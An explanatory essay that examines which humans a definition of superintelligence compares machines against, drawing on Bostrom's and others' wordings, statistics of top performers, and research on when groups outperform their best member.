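# Must superintelligence exceed the best individual human or humanity as a whole?

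## What does a definition of superintelligence measure machines against?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above the human level across most mental tasks. There is no agreed definition, but most definitions in use count a machine as superintelligent if it does much better than a chosen set of humans. Some authors choose the top expert in each field, some a large organisation of experts, and some the whole of humanity. The humans whose performance a machine must exceed are the *baseline*, and the distance by which it must exceed them is the *margin*.

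People can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they compare it with different things. Suppose a system is better at mathematics than any living mathematician and has a similar lead over the best person in every other profession. Suppose also that ten thousand mathematicians working together for a decade would do better than the system on a hard problem. The system is superintelligent if the standard is the best individual, but not if the standard is an organisation of experts. It isn't superintelligent by the standard of humanity as a whole either, if humanity gets credit for being able to assemble those mathematicians.

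### Two wordings from one philosopher

The comparison with individuals is the older one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes his definition: a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept the same baseline. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. (The first version of the paper dates from 1997, so some writers give that year.)

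Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat this definition word for word in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It replaces "the best human brains" in the earlier definition with "humans", which could mean typical humans, every individual human, or humans working together. A machine could meet the definition on one reading and fail it on another.

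Not much can be concluded from the change, though, because Bostrom probably still had outstanding individuals in mind in 2014 and just used a shorter phrase. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, quotes another sentence from his 2014 book, which refers to outperforming "the best current human minds". But readers usually meet the shorter phrase on its own. AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, a wiki entry last updated in December 2024, still gives the older wording as the definition.

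In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller used another wording in a questionnaire they sent to four groups of AI researchers and theorists, of whom 170 replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", then asked how soon after its arrival a machine would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom report these as estimates for superintelligence, but the question was about a machine that beats every individual in *most professions*. That is narrower than "virtually all domains of interest", and it doesn't compare the machine with a group like the ten thousand mathematicians.

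### Five things a definition must fix

A definition can settle the mathematicians' case only if it specifies which humans the machine is compared with, how those humans work together, what time and tools they have, which tasks both sides attempt, and how large the machine's lead must be.

Even the modest standard of a typical human is hard to define. Müller and Bostrom chose "a typical human" partly to avoid the contested phrase "human-level", but one expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is. Who counts as "the best human" changes from field to field and from year to year, though the phrase seems more precise.

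Bostrom discussed human groups more explicitly in his 1998 paper than in his famous 2014 sentence. He wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they do things no individual can, because they are not "intellects" and they perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Whether a machine must outperform such a group to count as a superintelligence is a separate question, and the definition only requires it to outperform individual brains.

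**Time and tools.** A short deadline favours a fast machine over a large group, because the group needs time to divide the work. Ten thousand people have a hundred thousand working years in a decade, but in an hour they would barely have time to organise themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a small example: a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner.

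Tools matter as much as time, because people with textbooks, computers and better training get more done than people without them. A definition relative to "humans" therefore has a baseline that moves as technology improves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. If humans may use any tool they can invent, they could first build a superintelligence and then solve the task with it, so no machine could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues propose freezing the humans' technology at a past date. That, or something like it, seems right, because otherwise the humans may be using a copy of the machine they are being compared with.

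Definitions that cover "practically every field" or "virtually all domains of interest" exclude a machine with a single talent. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass people in one area and are useless outside it, but that he uses the unqualified word for something more general. It is harder to decide what counts as a domain and how much weight each one should get. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, but only as an idealisation. This theoretical measure averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. They mention that the set could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest.

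The choice of tasks also affects which humans are harder to outperform. A large organisation is very good at designing an aircraft but very bad at quick repartee. If the list contains many tasks like repartee, the organisation may be easier for a machine to beat than a single gifted person.

**By what margin.** Good wrote "far", and Bostrom wrote "much" and later "greatly". None of these is a quantity. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is a rare attempt to put a number in their place, and in fact it fixes most of the five items at once. At the top level of the scale, an AI agent competes with ensembles of human experts (or with the best existing automated systems) on the same set of tasks, on the same infrastructure and under the same price caps. The tasks fall into families. For each family the margin is

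$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the agent's work and of the experts' work, $n$ is the number of tasks in the family, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides from task to task. The agent must reach a threshold, for instance $m \geq 2$, in every family. (The top level has further conditions, among them sustained self-improvement.)

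This rule is clear, but it doesn't measure the size of the agent's lead, which is what "greatly" was meant to convey. Dividing by $\sigma_\Delta$ makes $m$ a test of statistical significance. It shows how sure one can be that the agent is better at all, so a tiny lead will pass if there are enough tasks. Say the agent leads by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 tasks, $m$ is 0.5 and the agent fails. With 400 tasks, $m$ is 2 and it passes, although its lead is still 1 point. "Ensemble" also needs a number, because outperforming four experts is very different from outperforming four thousand.

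### Three baselines

The *best-individual baseline* is the top human expert in each field. It is already a sort of composite, since nobody is both the world's best mathematician and its best surgeon. Even a machine that only matched the top expert in every field would have a breadth that no person has ever had.

The *organisation baseline* is a large, well-coordinated group of experts who work together for years. The *all-of-humanity baseline* is the combined ability of everyone alive, which is vague unless an author explains how those abilities are combined. It is not necessarily the hardest of the three to beat, because people coordinate badly and spend most of their effort on other things. An imaginary organisation with perfect coordination might get further on a given problem than humanity actually does.

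A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion gave what seems to be the main reason for setting the bar above the best individual. If something special is supposed to happen once a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence, one should expect, on the face of it, something similar when an organisation reaches that level. Organisations passed individual humans in many respects long ago, and no runaway growth in their abilities followed. So either the level of the best individual isn't the one that matters, or machines differ from organisations in some way other than level. Another participant took roughly the first option, saying that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more general problem-solving power than any living person, but that Bostrom is really interested in something that could vastly outperform the entire human race. There is also a good case for the second option, because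 software can copy itself, while an organisation can't copy its best employee.

*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is a machine roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, and *ASI*, artificial superintelligence, is a machine well beyond that. Neither term specifies which humans the machine is compared with. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they add that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many of them, because current systems are. They reserve ASI for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts, though they grant that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, and no higher, would "arguably" also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Under Bostrom's 1998 wording, a machine much better than each top expert would count as ASI regardless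 of how it compared with the collective. A claim that "ASI is near" therefore can't be assessed until its author names a baseline and a margin.

### One AI can be a crowd

In practice, the machine being compared with humans may be many copies of one AI model rather than the single system assumed so far. A *model* is a large file of numbers, produced by training, together with the program that runs it. An *instance* is one running copy of the model. When a million people ask the same chatbot questions at the same moment, many instances are running, and each can run without information about what the others are doing.

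People can't be copied like this. A second great mathematician takes decades to train and turns out to be a different mathematician. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can start, halt and resume copies of an AI as needed, and can duplicate its memory along with its code, so that each copy begins with everything the original has learnt. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, so for every instance that can run today there could be more instances than there are human beings. This is an extrapolation, and they caution that more advanced models might need far more computing power per copy, and that companies might use much of the new capacity for research rather than for running models.

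Go back to the ten thousand mathematicians. They beat one instance of the system. Now the engineers rent more computers and run ten thousand instances, each of them better than any mathematician alive. The verdict may well flip, and yet nobody has improved the model. All that changed was the electricity bill. A definition that compares "an AI" with "humans" doesn't settle whether to judge the single copy or everything its owner can afford to run, and the answer can differ by a factor of thousands in working capacity. (The price caps in the Kardashev-style scale are one way to pin this down.)

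It also matters whether the copies form a team. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, credits a group with collective intelligence only if its joint output beats the best that any member could produce alone:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ produces on task $x$ in isolation, $g$ is what the group produces, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the way the agents interact. Agents that never read each other's outputs count here as separate agents rather than a group, however capable each one is. Running many of them can still be useful, since only one of ten thousand separate attempts at a proof needs to succeed, provided somebody can recognise it. But they don't build on each other's half-finished ideas, which is much of what the mathematicians spent their decade doing.

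Bostrom's definitions set a different bar for a group of machines depending on whether it counts as one intellect or as a collective. In 1998 he allowed a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers", so a group of machines could qualify where a group of scientists could not. His 2014 book has a separate category for groups, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* quotes him defining as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Existing organisations are cognitive systems in this sense, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reads him as reserving the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. Ten thousand linked instances would therefore have to beat the best human minds if they count as one intellect, but every company,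 government and research community on Earth if they count as a collective. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* objected that a threshold which shifts with the kind of entity can hardly contribute anything interesting to an argument.

Genewein and colleagues apply the same high standard to every system, so nobody has to decide where one AI ends and the next begins. They accept that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they require it to outperform large groups of experts however many instances it has. Under this definition, a lone system that beats every living person at everything may still not count as an ASI.

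## How good is the best human at a task, and who counts as the best?

"The best human" has at least three meanings. One is the *all-rounder*, the living person with the best overall record across a list of tasks. Another is the *composite*, an imaginary person who matches the top person in every field, playing chess as well as the world champion and operating as well as the best surgeon. The last is the *potential best*, the person who would do a task best if everyone alive had the chance to train for it.

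The best-individual baseline and Bostrom's 1998 definition both use the composite. A looser phrase such as "smarter than any human" sounds more like a comparison with the all-rounder, who is easier to beat. A machine that beats the champion of every field also beats each living person in every field, and so beats them overall, however the fields are weighted. But a machine that beats the best all-rounder may still lose to the champions. The winner of a decathlon has the highest points total over ten athletic events, but specialists would probably beat him in all ten, and they would probably also beat a machine that narrowly outscored him.

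### How far above average is a champion?

How much harder the composite is to beat depends on how far champions stand above everyone else. Suppose ability at some task follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, where distance from the average is usually measured in standard deviations (SD). About 2 percent of people lie more than 2 SD above the average, and about one in 740 lies more than 3 SD above it.

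If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of people below level $x$, the chance that all $n$ members of a randomly chosen group fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^n$. The larger the group, the higher $x$ must be before this is at all likely, so the best member of a large group tends to stand further out. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of finding the average position of the best member, includes a simple one: solve $\Phi(x)^n = 0.5264$ for $x$. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article, gives a direct formula for groups of up to 100 million:

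$$E[\text{best of } n] \approx (0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$$

The formula gives an expected maximum of about 3.2 SD above the average for 1,000 people and about 4.9 SD for a million. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 6.45 SD for ten billion people, and the same method gives about 6.4 SD for the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

The best member's lead over the average grows very slowly with the size of the group. Going from a thousand people to a million adds about 1.6 SD. Going from a million to everyone on Earth, which is 8,000 times as many people, adds only about 1.5 SD more. Among 8 billion people, the expected gap between the best and the second best is only about 0.15 SD.

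These figures are averages over many imaginary groups, but a real field has only one champion at a time. Grossmann calculates that the best of 1,000 people will be between 2.68 and 4.05 SD above the average in 95 percent of cases, so two fields of the same size can have champions of quite different strength by luck alone.

### Why nobody is best at everything

Talents go together to some extent, but much less reliably at the very top. If they always did, the same person might be the best at every task, and a composite of the best performers would be a real person.

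*Why the tails come apart* (2014), an online essay, explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are 4 SD above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 SD above. Probably none of the ten is also 2 SD above average in conscientiousness, but about ten of the 500 are. Their combined score is 5, compared with 4 for someone in the top group with average conscientiousness. The richest people in the model are therefore very intelligent, but not the most intelligent.

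In a large group, the person who is best at one ability is usually not the best at another, even when the two abilities are strongly correlated. In simulations for *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation must be about 0.78 for there to be an even chance that the same person in a group of ten is best at both. For a group of a hundred, it must be about 0.91. In a group of a million, it is close to impossible for one person to be best at both even with a correlation of 0.95, which is roughly the correlation between people's scores when they take the SAT, an American college admissions test, twice. As the number of people $n$ grows, the chance approaches $1/n$, the same as if the two abilities were unrelated.

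Some people seem to be exceptions because they are near the top of several fields, but the composite requires much more. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026) discusses Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a leading film actor, a state governor and a property millionaire. To match the composite, he would have to be the best actor alive, which few people would call him, and also the best mathematician.

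The same statistics give a rough idea of how far the all-rounder falls short. If every pair among $k$ abilities has correlation $r$, a person's average score across them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}$$

With ten abilities and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 0.74. The best all-rounder among 8 billion people would then average roughly 4.75 SD across the ten abilities, while the composite stands at 6.4 SD in each of them. Now take a machine that is 5 SD above the human average in all ten. It beats every living person overall, but loses to the champion in every single field. (If the ten abilities were unrelated, the all-rounder would average only about 2 SD, and the gap would be wider still.)

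### Champions of small fields

The calculation above assumes that all 8 billion people compete in every field, but most fields have far fewer entrants. If entrants were a random sample of humanity, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 SD above average, and the best of a million about 4.9 SD above. A machine at 4 SD in both fields would beat the best human in the small one but not in the large one. Whether a machine has beaten the best human at a task therefore depends partly on how many people have tried to be good at it.

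In a small field, the potential best is also far ahead of the actual champion. If natural ability is normally distributed, nearly 5 million living people have more of it than the expected champion of a field of 1,000. For a field of a million, about 4,500 do.

These numbers are probably too high, because people don't choose careers at random. Someone with a gift for mathematics is more likely to become a mathematician, so real entrants are better than a random sample. But a large field also has more teachers, textbooks and rivals, and these improve everyone's performance. The calculation leaves out this effect, which would make the champions of small fields weaker still.

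Where almost everyone has had a chance to compete, the best person who could have competed is only slightly better than the actual champion. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* examines a claim that opportunity is so scarce that thousands of people could have been better than the greatest athlete to date. It assumes that about 120 billion humans have ever lived, that the greatest actual athlete is a one-in-a-billion talent, and that talent follows a normal curve. Under those assumptions, only about 77 people would have been better. The estimate depends on billions of people having had a real chance at professional sport, which is debatable, but only an extreme change in the assumptions would raise it to thousands.

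The potential best human is no use as a test, because a machine can't be compared with someone who never took up the subject. But the potential best matters for claims about human limits. If a machine beats the five hundred people who work on an obscure problem, the limit of human ability may still be far above their level.

### Star performers

Human performance may not follow a normal curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes across 198 samples, using measures such as articles in leading journals, award nominations, election wins and goals. A power law fitted the data better than a normal curve in 186 of the samples. Extreme values are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a normal curve.

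A normal curve sometimes greatly underestimated the number of top performers. It predicts that about 35 of 25,006 authors in agriculture would publish ten or more articles in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years, but 460 did. It predicts that 5 of 3,313 Grammy nominees would have more than ten nominations, but 64 had that many.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the choice of measures may have caused much of this. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet to show how performance is distributed, such as including the full range of performers, covering a fixed period and comparing similar jobs. In data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, measures that came closer to meeting the conditions fitted a normal curve better. The objection partly applies to the original samples, which left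 out most ordinary performers, including researchers who never published in a top journal and musicians who were never nominated for an award. Some of the sports figures were career totals, which depend on how long an athlete competed as well as how well.

Aguinis later moved away from the pure power law too. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven curves on 229 samples totaling about 625,000 people. In 75 percent of the samples, the most likely curve had an exponential tail, which is longer than a normal curve's but thins out faster than a power law's. They attribute this to some people steadily adding to their total faster than others.

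The expected best depends greatly on the choice of curve. The table gives figures for the normal curve in standard deviations above the average, and figures for the other two curves in multiples of the average person's output. The power-law figures assume a decay rate of 3, chosen only as an example.

| People in the field | Normal curve (SD above average) | Exponential curve (times the average) | Power law (times the average) |
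|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 14 | about 890 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 23 | about 79,000 |

If output in a field of a million people follows an exponential curve, someone who outproduces 99 percent of the field has about 4.6 times the average output, but the best person has about 14 times the average. A machine that beats nearly all professionals could therefore still be far behind the best one. If output follows a power law, the gap can be wider, even between first and second place. In one simulated example from Joo and colleagues, with 1,000 people and a very heavy tail, the top person produced more than seven times as much as the runner-up.

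The exponential curve looks like the best guess for output because Joo and colleagues tested more alternatives. But output isn't the same as ability. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author of an article full credit for it, so a prolific scientist's total includes the work of many colleagues. Ability could be roughly normally distributed even if output is very unequal, so a definition of superintelligence should specify which one the machine must exceed. Bostrom's "smarter" suggests ability, but output should probably matter more to anyone worried about how much a machine could get done.

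### Testing a machine against the best

The strongest argument for using the best individual as the baseline is that people can test against it now. An organiser can identify and invite champions, set them the same problem as the machine and compare the results, but nobody can do this with ten thousand mathematicians working for a decade.

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest held in Tokyo in July 2025, twelve of the world's highest-ranked competitors had ten hours to write a program for one hard optimisation problem. A model from the AI company OpenAI had the same problem and the same time limit, and all entrants were ranked by their programs' scores. The model came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the contest's design is still a good example because it specifies who the humans are, how long they have and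 what counts as doing better.

The model beat eleven of the contest's twelve finalists but lost to Dębiak, so it didn't meet the best-individual baseline even in this one field. If he hadn't competed, it would have beaten every human finalist. A single contest is weak evidence in either direction, since the best person may be absent or have a bad day.

A good test must also distinguish between levels of performance at the top. O'Boyle and Aguinis found that the power law fitted better in only 31 of 42 samples of politicians. They suspected that their measure was too crude, because it gave a candidate who won by 1 percent the same credit as one who won by 25 percent. An exam has the same fault if both the champion and the machine get full marks. The humans taking the test also need to be motivated, because an expert paid by the hour may not try as hard as she would with her career at stake.

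Forecasters like this baseline for similar reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a milestone called top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. An error in estimating the best human's ability therefore shifts the ASI threshold by three times as much.

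Programming contests are an unusually convenient case, though. There is no world championship in management or in general wisdom, one of the fields Bostrom listed in 1998, and people disagree about who the best manager is. The most valuable expert work also takes months or years, so a ten-hour contest leaves most of it out. The comparison with the best human is therefore testable now only for short tasks with a clear score.

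A more basic objection is that humans achieve very little alone. A leading biologist uses instruments that other people built, reads papers that other people wrote and relies on students and technicians. A test that takes all of that away measures something that hardly ever happens in real science, but a test that lets her keep it compares the machine with a whole laboratory. Even sport has this problem. O'Boyle and Aguinis measured baseball players by home runs rather than runs batted in, because runs batted in depend on how well the previous batters did. They note that other players influence a golfer too.

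This objection seems right about what the baseline leaves out, but the baseline is still useful. If a machine beats the biologist when both have her usual tools and colleagues, it could probably take over her job, and an employer would want to know that. But this result wouldn't show that the machine could also replace the laboratory.

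## When does a group of people outperform its best member?

A laboratory can do things that its leading biologist couldn't do alone, but some groups do no better than their best member, and some do worse. Four people can push a car that none of them could move alone. If the same four play one side of a chess game together, they will probably do best by letting the strongest player choose the moves. The organisation baseline is therefore higher than the best-individual baseline only on some tasks, depending on how the members' efforts combine.

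In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine. The usual list has five classes: additive, disjunctive, conjunctive, compensatory and discretionary. In *Group Performance and Leadership*, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) compare a group's performance with its *potential*, which is what its members would achieve if they worked separately and someone then combined their work in the best possible way.

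### How contributions combine

On an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a tug of war as an example. If member $i$ contributes $x_i$, the potential is

$$G = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

When members' outputs add together, a group outproduces its best member as long as the others contribute something. If individual output follows an exponential distribution, the best of a million people produces about 14 times the average, so fifteen average workers together outproduce that person.

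A disjunctive task needs only one success. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a thousand people each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it about 63 percent of the time. Each additional person helps less, though. When everyone has a 50 percent chance, a second person raises the group's chance to 75 percent and a third raises it to 87.5 percent, but the twenty-first adds less than a one-in-a-million chance.

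*Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, says that a disjunctive group should only *match* its best member. This seems to conflict with the previous claim, but both are right, because "the best member" can mean the person who turned out to succeed or the person anyone would have picked in advance. In hindsight, the group did exactly as well as the member who found the answer. But nobody could have identified that member beforehand, when each of the thousand had only a 0.1 percent chance of success. The best-individual baseline requires picking one person in advance, so a crowd can do far better than that baseline on problems where luck plays a large part. If success depends entirely on skill, and one particular person always solves the problem while the other 999 never do, the crowd does no better than that person.

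Most hard problems probably lie in between. An expert with a 50 percent chance of solving a problem is as likely to succeed as a group of about 693 people with a 0.1 percent chance each. If she joins a thousand such people, the chance that at least one of them solves it rises from 63 to 82 percent.

On a conjunctive task, everyone must succeed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's example is a party of climbers roped together, who can go only as fast as the slowest of them. If each of $n$ people or steps has reliability $r$, and failures are independent, the chance that nothing fails is

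$$P = r^n$$

If twenty climbers must each get past the same overhang, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the whole party succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. This is much lower than any one member's chance alone, and every extra climber lowers it further.

Compensatory tasks are those where the group averages its members' judgements, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If each person's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors are independent and centred on the truth, the standard deviation of the average is

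$$\sigma_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose people guess the weight of a bull with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. The average of a hundred guesses has a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. An expert whose guesses have a standard deviation of 4 kilograms is much more accurate than any one of these people, but the average of seven of their guesses is slightly more accurate than one of hers.

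In a discretionary task, the group decides how to combine its members' contributions. It might take a vote, average everyone's guesses or follow one person, and the choice can matter as much as the members' ability. If the expert joins nine of the ordinary guessers, a plain average of the ten guesses has a standard deviation of about 3.0 kilograms. The best weighting gives her guess about 41 percent of the total weight and lowers the standard deviation to about 2.6. If the group instead follows a confident but ordinary guesser, the standard deviation is 10, much worse than the expert's alone.

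### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The best-known argument that large groups judge well is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a whole family of results that have grown out of it. Condorcet's version covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and the group decides by majority. If an odd number $n$ of voters each have an independent chance $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

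$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum is the chance that more than half the voters are right. If $p$ is 60 percent, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 percent of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98 percent of the time. About forty such voters are as accurate together as one expert who is right 90 percent of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 2 percent of the time, so a single voter picked at random is far more likely to be right than the group.

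Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because people read the same newspapers, learn from the same textbooks and look at the same evidence. Suppose 101 doctors examine the same scan. In 70 percent of cases the scan is clear, and each doctor has an 80 percent chance of diagnosing it correctly. In the other 30 percent it is misleading, and each has only a 40 percent chance. Overall, each doctor is right 68 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. With the shared scan it is right only about 71 percent of the time, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the scan is misleading.

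Nine doctors would do better than 101 here, with a majority that is right about 77 percent of the time, because a small group sometimes gets a misleading scan right by luck. A single doctor who was right 80 percent of the time would still beat a majority vote of the others, however many of them voted. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) describes the same advantage of small groups in two simple models. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments, and in the rest the best size was finite and often small.

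Correlation limits averages too. If the errors of any two people have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average becomes

$$\sigma_{\text{group}} = \sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the ordinary guessers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited crowd of them can't get its error below about 4.5 kilograms, the same as five independent guessers, so it will never beat the expert, whose error is 4 kilograms. Copies of a single AI model probably make highly correlated errors because they come from the same training, so a vote among a thousand copies may improve accuracy much less than a vote among a thousand people who are individually as accurate.

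### Why real groups fall short

A group's actual performance is its potential, minus what it loses by working together, plus what it gains. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine groups of four people who can each pull 100 kilograms alone but only 105 kilograms together. Each group outperforms any of its members but loses nearly three quarters of its 400-kilogram potential.

Coordination causes some of the losses. In brainstorming experiments, people who list ideas in separate rooms usually produce more distinct ideas in total than the same number of people meeting together, mainly because only one person at a time can speak in a meeting. The ideas from the meetings are also no better on average.

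People can also lose motivation in a group. They make less effort when nobody can identify their contribution, or when it seems to make little difference. Some hold back because they suspect others are doing the same. These losses tend to grow with the size of the group, which is one reason adding people to a large project brings diminishing returns.

A group may also ignore a member who has the right answer. In a 1954 experiment by E. Paul Torrance, US Air Force crews of one pilot, one navigator and one gunner tried to solve a problem. About one crew in ten failed to choose the correct solution when the pilot had it before the discussion, compared with a third when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it. The formula for disjunctive tasks assumes that the group will recognise a correct answer. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof that anyone can check, but much less reasonable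 for a business strategy. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose correct solutions are hard to demonstrate, even when the members don't interact.

### Groups against the best individual

Some experiments have compared groups with the best of the same number of people working alone. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues reported one in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Each of ten letters stood for a different digit, and the participants had to discover the code. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, proposed a hypothesis about the code and learnt whether it was correct. For example, if a solver asks for A + B and receives CD, C must stand for 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. An equation with more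 letters can reveal more at once, but it is harder to think up and to interpret.

Individuals and groups of two to five each worked on two such problems. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex equations. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups and, according to Scientific American, did only as well as two separate people.

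Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on cryptarithmetic puzzles, where letters replace the digits in a sum. So there is decent evidence that discussion can help a group outperform its best member, at least on short problems where people can check each step.

Groups also do well on some logic puzzles. The Wason selection task asks which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". *Making better decisions in groups* reports a success rate of 10 to 20 percent for individuals and around 70 percent for groups. If each person had a 15 percent chance of solving the task alone, a group would need seven or eight people to have a 70 percent chance of including someone who could. If the groups were smaller than that, some of them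 must have solved the task when no member would have done so alone.

However, these results provide very little evidence about how groups compare with the world's best individuals. The best of three randomly chosen people is, on average, only about 0.85 SD above the mean, a level that roughly one person in five reaches. A trio that beats this person might still lose badly to the world's best solver, who may be 6 SD above the mean. For the organisation baseline, the relevant comparison is between a group of world-class solvers and one such solver. The experiments suggest that three would probably beat one, but none of them tested people at that level.

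### Is there a general ability of groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a single factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. If one exists, we might not be able to tell how intelligent a group is from its best member's score.

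"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" reports two studies of 699 people in 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores on the tasks, against 18 percent for the next largest. A group's score on the main factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The members' average intelligence correlated with the checkers result at 0.18 and the most intelligent member's score at 0.13, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

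The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave a similar factor and ended with an architectural design task. When people did this task alone, their intelligence predicted how well they did, with a correlation of 0.33, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not reliably predict how well the group did. Across both studies, the correlation between the collective factor and the most intelligent member's score was only 0.19. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if they divided speaking turns more equally. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

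Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together was the strongest predictor of this factor, followed by the members' individual skill and the group's composition. Woolley also co-wrote this analysis. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed data from the same number of studies and groups. They now favour a more complicated model, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning under the general one.

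Other researchers doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the case for it was not yet sufficient. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, argues from experiments with online groups that performance depends more on task requirements and how members communicate. *High-performing teams* reports an independent test in which none of turn-taking, scores on the eyes test or the share of women was significantly related to collective intelligence. It also cites meta-analyses that put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.31, higher than the original studies suggest.

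Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. With forty groups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the first study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the best member's intelligence. It also assigned people to groups at random, and few groups would have contained anyone exceptional.

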